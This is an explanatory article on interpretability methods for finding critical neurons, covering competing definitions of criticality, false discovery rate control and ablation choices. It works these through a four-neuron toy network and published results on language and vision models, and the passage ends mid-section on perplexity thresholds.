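# Finding critical neurons in trained neural networks: search methods, statistical guarantees and reliability

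## Two meanings of "critical neuron" and how a selection can be wrong

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum (often one that replaces negative values with zero) and outputs a single number, called its activation on that input. Each layer works from the activations of earlier layers, and the last layer produces the output. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Because no person chooses the weights, nobody knows beforehand what any given neuron does.

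Large networks have millions of neurons, and many researchers suspect that a particular prediction depends on only a few. Knowing which ones would let researchers study those few instead of the whole network, check whether a prediction relies on something irrelevant, or find out how easily the network breaks. Several groups have published methods for finding these "critical neurons", and some of these methods come with a statistical bound on how many of the selected neurons are wrong. But whether a selected neuron is wrong depends on what "critical" means, and researchers use the word for two different things, often adding a third claim.

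### Influence, information and description

The causal claim is that the output depends on the neuron. The usual test is ablation. Researchers replace the neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or the neuron's average, let the rest of the network run as before, and see how the output changes. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) use "critical" in this sense in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They set groups of neurons in a language model to zero and call a group critical if the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rises at least tenfold.

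In a 70-billion-parameter model they found a critical group with three members. Asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one of the three at zero and 0.46 with two. With all three at zero the probability was 0.000005. So it is the group that is critical here, and someone who tested its members one at a time could easily have passed them over. (All three are outputs of a weight matrix called the down-projection, which not everyone would count as neurons.)

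The informational claim is that reading the neuron reveals something about the output. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) defines critical neurons by mutual information, without reference to switching them off. Working back from the output, it looks in each layer for the neurons that hold the most information about those already chosen in the layer after it.

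The descriptive claim is that the neuron responds to something a person can name. In an image classifier, Vu and colleagues found a neuron that was active on one group of goldfish pictures and inactive on another, and noticed that one group showed single fish and the other showed shoals. They said they had not examined whether this visual concept corresponds to the way the network processes the pictures. Their caution is right, because showing that a neuron detects shoals requires different evidence from showing that it separates two groups of predictions.

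These claims are easy to confuse. *NeuCEPT* selects neurons by information, yet its abstract also describes them as having "strong influence on the model's predictions". Vu and colleagues' ablation tests on a small digit classifier give the second claim some support, but it doesn't follow from how they chose the neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, measured how much the two senses can differ in practice, using a multilingual version of BERT, an early language model. Their neurons are the 768 coordinates of the vector that represents a word at a given layer. They ranked these neurons in three ways by relevance to grammatical attributes such as tense or gender. Two rankings came from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read an attribute off the activations. The third compared average activations between, for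 example, past-tense and present-tense words.

They then scored each ranking on how well a probe could read the attribute from the top-ranked neurons alone, and on whether altering those neurons changed the attribute of the word the model predicted. The ranking that was best for reading from a small number of neurons was mostly the worst for changing the output. The simple comparison of averages usually came last at reading and first at changing. The rankings overlapped more than chance would produce, so the information in a neuron and the model's use of it are related, though not interchangeable.

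A neuron that looks unused under one intervention may look used under another. Antverg and Belinkov found these differences between rankings by shifting activations towards the average for the other attribute value. When they zeroed neurons instead, the rankings gave nearly the same results, and in most settings they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in an early layer without changing the error rate.

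### A network with four neurons

A network small enough to check by hand makes the differences plain. Its inputs have a hidden property h, which equals 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half. Think of h as "this film review is positive". Three neurons, a1, a2 and a4, all equal h. The remaining one, a3, is always 1. The network outputs 1 when

a1 + a2 + 2·a3 + 0·a4 > 2.7

and outputs 0 otherwise. The correct answer is h. When h = 1 the sum is 4, when h = 0 it is 2, and the network is always right.

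| Neuron | Activation | Weight | Does the output change if this neuron alone goes to zero? | Information about the output, read alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | h | 1 | No | 1 bit, all there is |
| a2 | h | 1 | No | 1 bit, all there is |
| a3 | always 1 | 2 | Yes, whenever h = 1 | None |
| a4 | h | 0 | No | 1 bit, all there is |

The neurons a1 and a2 are duplicates. Zeroing one of them lowers the sum for a positive review from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.7. Zeroing both lowers it to 2, and the network outputs 0 for every input. The network therefore depends on the pair but not on either neuron alone.

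The constant a3 carries no information about the review, yet zeroing it damages the network as much as zeroing the pair does. Replacing it with its average, which is 1, would change nothing, so whether a3 looks critical depends on the replacement value. The neuron a4 predicts the output perfectly but contributes nothing to it, because its weight is zero. A researcher who looked at the inputs on which a4 is active would correctly say that it detects positive reviews, but this has no bearing on how the network reaches its answer.

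A stricter, informational test is whether a neuron adds any information about the output when all the other neurons are already known. Neurons that fail this test are called null neurons. Here all four fail, because the constant carries no information and each of the other three only repeats information that the remaining two already provide.

### Counting mistakes

Precision is the share of selected neurons that are critical. Recall is the share of critical neurons that are selected. Computing either requires knowing which neurons are critical, and that depends on which meaning of "critical" is used.

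Suppose a method applied to the small network returns a1 and a4. If a critical neuron is one that carries information about the output when read alone, the correct set is a1, a2 and a4, so precision is 100% and recall is two thirds. If it is one whose ablation changes the output by itself, the correct set is just a3, and both scores are zero. If it is one that belongs to any group whose joint ablation breaks the network only if every member is included, the correct set is a1, a2 and a3, so precision is one half and recall is one third. A published precision figure therefore means little unless the paper states which sense of "critical" it uses.

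In a real network, nobody knows which neurons are relevant, so researchers run a statistical test on each neuron, using a sample of inputs, and keep the neurons that pass. A test at the 5% level wrongly passes an irrelevant neuron 5% of the time, so if a layer has 10,000 irrelevant neurons, about 500 of them will pass. If the layer also has 100 relevant neurons and the test detects 80 of them, the final list will have about 580 neurons. Recall is then 80%, but precision is only about 14%, and researchers can't tell from the list which neurons are relevant.

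This is the multiple-testing problem. Enkhbayar (2025) raises it in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* for a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent a layer's activations using a few active features from a very large set. If none of 32,000 features is related to the question, a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 1,600 false findings.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time, which did not correct for the number of places tested, found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing. It correlates combinations of the model's neurons with the sentiment of 300 film-review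 sentences and, again without correction, finds "significant" results.

The crude remedy is to make each test much stricter. Testing each of 10,000 neurons at a level of 0.05 divided by 10,000 keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%, but misses many relevant neurons whose signal is moderate. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a looser target that has since become standard. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of false findings in a procedure's list, averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure on fresh data. A procedure that controls the FDR at 10% keeps that average at or below 10%.

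The FDR is an average over repetitions, so a researcher with only one list doesn't know what share of its entries is wrong. For example, if nine out of ten repetitions give lists with 5% wrong entries and the tenth gives a list with 55%, the FDR is 10%.

The problem is worse when neurons resemble one another. Suppose the 10,000 irrelevant neurons are exact copies of a single neuron. They pass or fail the 5% test together, so the list is empty 95% of the time and holds all 10,000 the other 5%. *On stepdown control of the false discovery proportion* spells out the convention that an empty list has no wrong entries, so the FDR is 5%, below a 10% target. Yet every nonempty list consists entirely of irrelevant neurons. Because of the same convention, the FDR equals one minus the expected precision only for procedures that always select something. No real layer is this extreme, but activations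 in a layer tend to be correlated, and *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that correlation between test statistics can make the share of errors in one list very different from the average share.

Researchers sometimes misread the bound. Enkhbayar selected 129 sparse-autoencoder features at a target FDR of 10%, using knockoffs (artificial copies of each variable that have no link of their own to the output). Enkhbayar correctly describes the target as an expectation when explaining the set-up, but later recommends reporting that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The method doesn't guarantee this, because it limits only the expected proportion of false positives. Those 129 features could include five false ones or forty without violating the guarantee.

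Stronger bounds support statements about a single list. They limit the false discovery exceedance, which is the probability that the share of wrong entries exceeds a chosen ceiling. *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance* (2021) gives the example of a procedure with at least a 95% chance of producing no more than 10% false findings in a single run. *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion* (2018) derives bounds of this kind that also apply to knockoff selections. Such a bound could in principle justify a corrected version of Enkhbayar's sentence, with a stated confidence level and probably a less favorable percentage.

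### What a guarantee could be about

Even a correct bound on false findings addresses only one way a selection can be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error from several other failures: the best available explanation may fit the network badly, incompatible explanations may fit it equally well, or the measured quantity may not be the one the claim is about. Standard statistics mostly deals with estimation error. For a list of critical neurons, it helps to ask about data, relevance, omissions and retraining separately.

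More data can correct some errors in a selection but not others. In the four-neuron network, zeroing a3 lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points because it makes the output wrong for every input with h = 1. Someone who measured this on 20 inputs, 13 of them with h = 1, would report a drop of 65 points. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and it narrows with more inputs. But a researcher who measures only correlation will not discover that a4 is unused, however many inputs they add.

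FDR control addresses whether the selected neurons are relevant at all, but it depends on how irrelevance is defined, and that choice can reverse the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports probes that predict sentiment from the layers of a trained BERT. The probes did much better than random guessing on every layer, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 copies of the network with random weights. The layers did contain information about sentiment, but this test could not show that training had put it there.

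A selection can be wrong because it misses critical neurons. A bound on false findings doesn't limit these omissions, since a procedure that always returns an empty list has an FDR of zero. Some omissions don't depend on sample size. For example, ablating neurons one at a time in the small network will miss a1 and a2 however many inputs one uses.

Another trained copy of the network may have different critical neurons. Suppose a second round of training produced a network that outputs 1 when a2 + a4 + 2·a3 exceeds 2.7. It gives the same answer as the first on every input, but a1 is now the idle neuron, and a4, which did nothing before, is now one of the pair that the network cannot lose. A bound that averages over samples of inputs assumes fixed weights, so it could hold for the first network and give no information about the second.

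## What ablating a neuron measures

An ablation result is a difference between two runs of the same network. Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss, which is large when the outputs are bad. Write L(x) for the loss on an input x, and L(x, a ← r) for the loss on the same input when a researcher overwrites the activation a with a replacement value r and lets the later layers run as usual. The ablation effect is

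effect = E[ L(x, a ← r) − L(x) ]

where E stands for the average over inputs (and over r, if r is random). For a group of neurons, the researcher overwrites the whole group in the same run.

The loss can compare the ablated network's output with either the correct answer or the intact network's output. With the correct answer as the reference, the effect can be negative, because some neurons make a network worse. A comparison with the intact network's output counts any change as damage, even one that corrects an error. In the four-neuron network the two comparisons agree, because the intact network is always right, and accuracy can replace the loss.

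The remaining term, the replacement value r, causes most of the problems. There is no activation value that means "this neuron is absent", so the researcher has to substitute some value, and the later layers will process it like any other activation.

### Choosing the replacement

The simplest way to ablate a neuron is to set its output to zero and measure the effect. This is a small change for a neuron that already outputs zero on most inputs, but a drastic one for a neuron that normally outputs 50.

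Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean over many inputs keeps the constant part of the activation and removes only the variation from input to input, so it measures how much that variation matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled than zeroing, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. But the neuron may never produce its mean value. For example, a1 is always 0 or 1, and its mean is 0.5.

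Resampling replaces the neuron's value with the one it had on another input, drawn at random. The neuron does produce such values, but they are often wrong for the current input, so the effect includes the errors that this wrong information causes in later layers. Counterfactual ablation uses an input chosen to differ in only one respect. For example, swapping activations between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language or sentence structure, so the effect measures the neuron's part in distinguishing the two landmarks. Someone has to construct these pairs, and for many behaviours it isn't clear how.

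Adding noise to the activation leaves some of its information intact, so the effect mostly measures how sensitive the output is to a disturbance. In the small network, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 makes the output wrong on about 17% of inputs when added to the constant neuron, a3, and on about 4% when added to a1. The constant neuron looks more important only because its weight is twice as large.

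The remaining option is to search for the constant that reduces the network's performance least. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed this and named it optimal ablation. The table gives the accuracy of the four-neuron network under four of these choices.

| Neurons replaced | Zero | Mean | Value from a random input | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 alone | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
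| a1 and a2 together | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| a3 alone | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| a4 alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Replacing the constant a3 lowers accuracy only when the replacement is zero, because every other choice is either a3's constant value or one that works as well. Replacing both a1 and a2 lowers accuracy by 50 points whatever the replacement. The network classifies every review as negative when the replacements are zeros, and as positive when they are means, because the sum is then always 3.

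The 75% entry results from replacing a neuron's value with its value on another input. If the network is processing a negative review and a1 receives the value 1 from a positive one, the sum rises from 2 to 3 and the output is wrong. This happens in a quarter of the random pairings. Ablating one neuron at a time therefore misses the duplicates when the replacement is zero or the mean, but finds them when it is a value from another input.

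### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a neuron's activation can harm a network's performance. Deletion removes the information that the original activation carried about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information. The replacement either makes the network treat the input as a different one or conflicts with the activations of the untouched neurons, producing a combination that never occurred in training.

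The 50 points lost by ablating a1 and a2 together are due to deletion, since no constants in their place avoid the loss. The 50 points lost by zeroing a3 are due to spoofing, because a3 held no information about the review. The 25 points lost by resampling a1 are also due to spoofing, since a2 still supplies everything the network needs. That 25-point loss still matters to anyone looking for influence, because it shows that a1 can change the output, but it doesn't show that the network needs a1.

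Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from another real input can produce a combination of activations that no real input produces, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons always fall within a circle of radius 1. Take the first activation from the point (1, 0) and the second from the point (0, 1), both of which occur naturally. The combination (1, 1) lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. With enough swaps, this happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. Resampling a1 in the small network also produces a combination that never occurs naturally, a1 = 1 with a2 = 0.

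The later layers determine whether an unnatural combination matters. Any value of a4 is harmless because its weight is zero. Grant and colleagues worry more about combinations that activate a pathway that real inputs don't activate. Such a pathway can produce the output the researcher predicted, so the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

### Constants that networks depend on

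Large language models contain real counterparts of a3. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the hidden state, the set of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has a few thousand of these numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, up to four of about 40,000 numbers were enormous. The largest averaged about 2,557, while the median was about 0.2. The enormous values appeared in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and varied little from text to text. They are single entries of the hidden state rather than neurons in the strict sense, but replacing them raises the same question.

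Sun and colleagues overwrote these entries once, in the layer where they first appear, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five standard tests.

| Model and measure | Intact | Entries set to zero | Entries set to their means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
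| LLaMA2-13B, accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of entries of ordinary size did no damage. That control shows that the massive entries are special, but only the mean replacement shows that the models depend on a fixed value there and not on its small variations. In later layers, attention (the mechanism that lets the computation at one token draw on other tokens) concentrates on the tokens with massive entries, and these tokens contribute nearly the same amount to every result.

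Zeroing a large constant activation doesn't always make a model collapse. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models. Zeroing raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to over 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B and from 10.89 to about 110 in Falcon-7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B. Replacing the activations with their means was harmless in all three. Owen and colleagues found no clear predictor of which models will collapse. Qin and colleagues also used zeroing to find the critical group of three in a 70-billion-parameter model, so the collapse alone doesn't show whether that model lost information or a constant.

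The same thing happens in image models. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, studied register tokens, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Zeroing them in a small version of the image model DINOv3 cut classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with mean values, matching noise or registers from other images kept accuracy within 0.1 points of 62.0%. A probe could read the image's class from individual registers, so they held the relevant information, but the classifier apparently didn't need it from them.

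But some effects persist under mean replacement. When Parodi and colleagues applied it to the token that summarises the whole image, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as with zeros.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson begin with a question: how well could the network have done without this component? Their replacement is

r* = the constant r that minimises E[ L(x, a ← r) ]

where the loss compares the output with that of the intact network. The argument for it is short. Take any other replacement that carries no information about the current input, whether it is fixed or random. Its expected loss is an average, over the values it can take, of the loss that each value would cause as a constant. None of those losses is lower than the loss at r*, so their average isn't either. Optimal ablation therefore gives the smallest effect of any replacement that removes all the information. If another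 such method reports a larger effect, the excess must be spoofing, because r* removes the same information at a lower cost.

The effect that remains at r* may not come purely from deletion because, as Li and Janson concede, every available constant might mislead the network a little. The best constant also depends on the inputs used to find it. In practice, they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the method of small corrective steps also used to train networks, so each component needs a short, separate optimisation.

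They tested the method on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". The components were attention heads (units that move information between tokens) and whole blocks of neurons. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11% of the effect under zeroing, 33% of that under the mean and 18% of that under resampling. If the argument is right, most of the effect those three methods measured on this task came from spoofing.

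Optimal ablation also changes the search for circuits, in which researchers keep a small set of connections and ablate the rest. With 1,000 connections kept, Li and Janson used it to find circuits whose loss was 88% lower than with resampling, 62% lower than with means and 32% lower than with counterfactual values. The gains over resampling and means are partly due to how optimal ablation is defined, which guarantees that its loss is no higher than theirs on the same circuit. That guarantee doesn't extend to counterfactual values, because they carry some information about the input.

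Other researchers had worked out a circuit for the same task by hand. Under the older replacements, automated searches found smaller circuits with about 85% lower loss than the handmade one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size had only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had inflated a good circuit's loss under the older measures, which is plausible if one trusts the handmade circuit.

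Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found less of an advantage for optimal constants in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits. They ran one search method with three replacements on the same task in GPT-2-small and measured how far the resulting circuits departed from the full model (zero is ideal). Counterfactual values scored 0.03, means 0.29 and optimal constants 0.30. But the benchmark scores every circuit using counterfactual values, which favours circuits found that way. Mueller and colleagues also did not learn the constants jointly with the circuit, as Li and Janson do. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, the advantage of counterfactual values disappeared. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery, counterfactual values scored 0.73, optimal constants 0.77 and means 0.78.

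Li and Janson also use their method to find where a model recalls facts. Researchers usually add noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restore the original activations of a few layers, and measure how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. In the larger GPT-2-XL, Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimised constant. The best group of five attention layers then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem unimportant, average recovery fell from 7.0% under noise to 1.7%. Using the constant gives a sharper contrast between layers, but the result may not be more accurate, because nobody has an independent record of where GPT-2-XL recalls these facts.

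### Whether the choice changes the ranking

The choice of replacement affects a list of critical neurons only if it changes their ranking, and sometimes the ranking hardly changes. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean replacement of the 1% of units most associated with each of a range of grammatical patterns. The accuracy drops under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, but 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five models are almost zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same, whereas GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. Checking the averages first is an easy way to find out whether the choice is likely to matter.

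Strong effects can persist when mean ablation replaces zero ablation. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zero ablation of five selected attention heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics problems by 40.6, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. The difference was smaller than the variation between samples of problems.

Rankings depend more on the replacement value when components have subtler roles. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablates heads in GPT-2-small one at a time and ranks them to find backup heads, which take over when others fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values and 0.75 with means. Zeroing also came last when Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one based on counterfactual values. The rank correlations were 0.59 for zeroing,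 about 0.83 for means and for resampling, and 0.91 for optimal constants.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablating the chosen neurons tests whether they are necessary, while keeping them and replacing everything else tests whether they are sufficient. The same neurons can pass either test and fail the other.

If we keep a1 in the small network and set the other three neurons to their means, the sum is 3.5 for a positive review and 2.5 for a negative one, so the network classifies every review correctly. a1 is therefore sufficient, although zeroing it showed that it isn't necessary. If we set the other three to zero instead, the sum never exceeds 1 and the network classifies every review as negative. This makes a1 look insufficient, but only because zeroing also removes the constant a3.

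*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar split in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. One set of attention heads preserved about 70% of the model's accuracy when all other heads were zeroed, yet zeroing only that set lowered accuracy by less than 6%. The paper suggests that such scores can reflect redundancy, or the removal of heads that were interfering.

Sufficiency tests replace far more of the network than necessity tests do, so the choice of replacement value can matter more. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing a circuit from a language model gave necessity scores of 81%, 74% and 75% when it was replaced with zeros, means and resampled values, respectively. Keeping only that circuit preserved 33%, 5% and 3% of the predictions under the same three replacements. Reporting only the 33% would give a misleading picture of how much the circuit does alone.

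Heimersheim and Nanda describe two related tests that swap activations between inputs. Noising inserts an activation from a corrupted input into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising inserts an activation from the clean input into a corrupted run to see what restores it. For example, the clean input could be a positive review and the corrupted input a negative one. With a3 in place, the small network outputs 1 if either a1 or a2 is 1. Noising a1 doesn't change the output, because a2 is still 1, but denoising a1 flips the output to positive. If the threshold were 3.5 instead of 2.7, the network would need both neurons, so noising either one would change the output but denoising only one would not.

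Denoising is a weaker test of sufficiency than keeping a set of neurons and replacing everything else, because a late-layer neuron copied from the clean run carries the results of all the earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring one late neuron brings the answer back, even though that neuron depends on an attention head in the previous layer.

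The two kinds of test also lead to different smallest sets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smallest set that reproduces a behaviour includes only one of several interchangeable parts, while the smallest set whose removal eliminates the behaviour must include them all. When parts work only together, reproducing the behaviour requires all of them, but removing any one eliminates it. In the small network, a search for sufficiency may therefore return a1 on one run and a2 on the next, while a search for necessity returns both.

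Removing enough neurons damages any network, so a necessity test needs a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, remove a random set of the same size and define

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / intact accuracy.

They applied it to language models with between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. For each task, they chose the neurons that ranked in the top 10% by estimated effect on at least half of the examples. Zeroing these neurons gave a necessity of about 51 points, and the study's conclusions held when they used means instead of zeros. The models depended heavily on the chosen neurons, but these made up only about 4% of the top-ranked neurons for a typical example, so the selection missed most of the neurons that mattered for that example.

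## Searching for the smallest set of neurons whose removal breaks a network

A necessity test needs a set of neurons to remove, and somebody has to find that set first. Qin and colleagues state the problem for language models in terms of perplexity. Let PPL be a model's perplexity on some text, and PPL(S) its perplexity on the same text when every neuron in a set S outputs zero, which they call masking. Then

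damage(S) = log10( PPL(S) / PPL )

and the task is to find the smallest S whose damage reaches a threshold ε. Their tenfold rise corresponds to ε = 1.

Testing every set of neurons is the sure way to find the smallest one that breaks the network, but N neurons form 2^N sets, or about 10^30 for just 100 neurons. Searching only small sets doesn't help much. Qin and colleagues' figures imply that Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models they tested, has about 62 million neurons, which form about 6 × 10^29 sets of four. At a thousand tests per second, trying them all would take more than a billion times the age of the universe.

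A fast exact method probably doesn't exist. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that finding the neurons whose loss eliminates a behaviour, or the smallest set that is enough to produce it, is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof was written with biological circuits in mind and covers the worst case, so a fast heuristic may still do well on the networks people train, but it can't be expected to guarantee the smallest set.

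"Smallest" can also mean either irreducible or minimum. A set is irreducible if it stops working when any of its members is left out. It is a minimum if no smaller set in the network works. In the four-neuron network, the duplicates a1 and a2 are an irreducible pair under zeroing, but not a minimum, because zeroing a3 alone is enough. Checking irreducibility takes at most 2^k tests for a set of k neurons, which is easy when k is 4. Checking whether the set is a minimum requires searching the smaller sets across the whole network.

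### Ranking first, then masking

Most searches avoid the problem by scoring each neuron separately and removing neurons in order of score. The score that takes the least computation is the average size of a neuron's activation, which assumes that zeroing a large activation disturbs the later layers more than zeroing a small one. This score doesn't account for how the later layers use the activation. In the small network, a4 scores as high as a1 and a2, although its weight is zero.

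The gradient takes the later layers into account. Written ∂L/∂a, it is the rate at which the loss changes when the activation a changes slightly, and a standard algorithm computes it for every neuron at once, with one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Multiplying the rate by the size of the change gives an estimate of the ablation effect:

L(x, a ← r) − L(x) ≈ (r − a) · ∂L/∂a

When the replacement value is zero, the right-hand side is −a · ∂L/∂a, and its absolute value is a common score. This is a first-order estimate because it is based on a linear approximation of the loss between the old activation and the new one.

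The estimate is good for small changes, but zeroing a neuron is often a large change. Suppose the small network outputs the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (sum − 2.7))) instead of a hard 0 or 1, and the loss on a positive review is the negative natural logarithm of that probability.

| Neurons set to zero | First-order estimate of the rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.00002 | 0.05 |
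| a1 and a2 | 0.00005 | 7.0 |
| a3 | 0.00005 | 7.0 |
| a4 | 0 | 0 |

The sum for a positive review is 4, well above the threshold, so small changes hardly affect the loss and the gradient is almost zero. The gradient therefore doesn't reflect the steep rise in loss at lower sums. The second row has another problem, because a first-order estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates. Even if each of those is accurate, the total can't represent neurons that matter only in combination.

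After ranking the neurons, researchers usually use greedy masking. They mask the first neuron on the list, then the first two, then the first three, and stop when the damage reaches the threshold. This takes at most N tests, and far fewer if the ranking is good, but it only tests sets that consist of the first neurons on the list. If the list for the small network begins a4, a1, a2, the search returns all three, even though a4 is idle, and never tests a1 and a2 by themselves.

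A more careful version tests every remaining neuron after each removal, then removes the one whose removal does the most damage. It needs roughly N tests per step, and its first choice can still be wrong. In the small network, replacing any single neuron's activation with its mean has no effect, so the first choice is arbitrary.

Searches for the smallest sufficient set have the same difficulty. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* searches by minimising the loss plus a penalty on the set's size. Other methods start with the whole network and delete any connection whose removal does no harm. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that these methods can miss backup components, because deleting a backup looks harmless while the main component still works.

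### Three to 45 neurons

Qin and colleagues rank neurons by how much they react to noise. They take one 30-token text from Wikipedia and convert it to the numbers the model works with. They then make 100 noisy copies by adding random values with a standard deviation of 5, and score each neuron by

score = average over the noisy copies of | activation on the text − activation on the noisy copy |

The second stage masks neurons in order from the top of this list, adding one at a time, until perplexity on the text has risen tenfold. The whole search takes about a hundred runs of the model, plus one for each neuron masked.

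The search rests on two stated assumptions: sensitive neurons are more likely to be critical, and the most critical ones are near the top of the list. Neither holds in the small network. Noise that changes whether a review looks positive moves a1, a2 and a4 equally, while a3 never moves and so ranks last. The search therefore returns two or three of the neurons that move and misses a3, whose removal alone would have been enough. In a large model, the score also favors neurons with large outputs, because it isn't scaled to a neuron's usual output. A neuron that outputs 1,000 and moves by 1% scores ten times as high as one that outputs 1 and doubles.

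Still, in each of 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the search found a small set of neurons whose removal severely damaged the model. It stopped after 3 to 45 neurons, with a median of five, and six models needed only three. Model size made no obvious difference. The smallest and largest models both needed three, and Qwen2.5-32B needed 45. The damage varied enormously. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.4 to 101 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 10 to about 6 × 10^21 in Gemma-7B.

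Masking up to 1,000 random neurons did far less damage in the three largest models, and so did masking neurons chosen by activation size or gradient. The gradient comparison is limited because Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by the gradient alone, not by the gradient multiplied by the activation, which is the usual estimate of the effect of zeroing a neuron.

The same three large models scored zero on seven benchmarks after masking. Several of the scoring rules are unusual. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a model earned credit if code could be extracted from its answer, whether or not the code worked. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an answer passed if it contained two of six signs of reasoning, such as an arithmetic symbol or the word "therefore". Nobody checked whether the answer was correct, which helps explain why the intact models scored 91% to 98%. These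 scores are weak evidence of how capable the intact models were. The zeros are more credible, because a model that fails such lenient tests is producing nonsense, and the sample outputs, such as long rows of backslashes, confirm this. But because the masked models can't write a sentence, their zeros on seven benchmarks amount to one finding and don't show that the neurons serve seven abilities.

In the most informative experiment, Qin and colleagues took two models and masked every possible subset of the four neurons they had found.

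| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

If masking each of the four neurons in the 1B model multiplied perplexity by the same factor whether it was masked alone or with the others, masking all four would give a perplexity of about 19.6. The actual perplexity is about 80,000 times higher. This is the same pattern as with a1 and a2, but in a real language model and with four neurons instead of two.

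### Whether the sets are the smallest

Qin and colleagues conclude from this table that their method "accurately identifies the minimal neuron set". The table shows that the sets for these two models are irreducible, but not that they are the smallest possible, because it covers only 16 of the sets that can be formed from tens of millions of neurons. A different group of two or three neurons might do the same damage.

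For the other 19 models, the subset results don't show even that the sets are irreducible. The 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B are the first 45 entries in a ranking, and some could be unnecessary, like a4. Putting them back one at a time would take 45 runs of the model and would reveal any neuron whose removal isn't needed to break the network. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which searches for sufficient circuits in simulations built from maps of real nervous systems, describes its set sizes as "best-found, not proven minimal", and the same description would fit these results.

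The sizes also depend on the threshold. Qin and colleagues tried several in three models.

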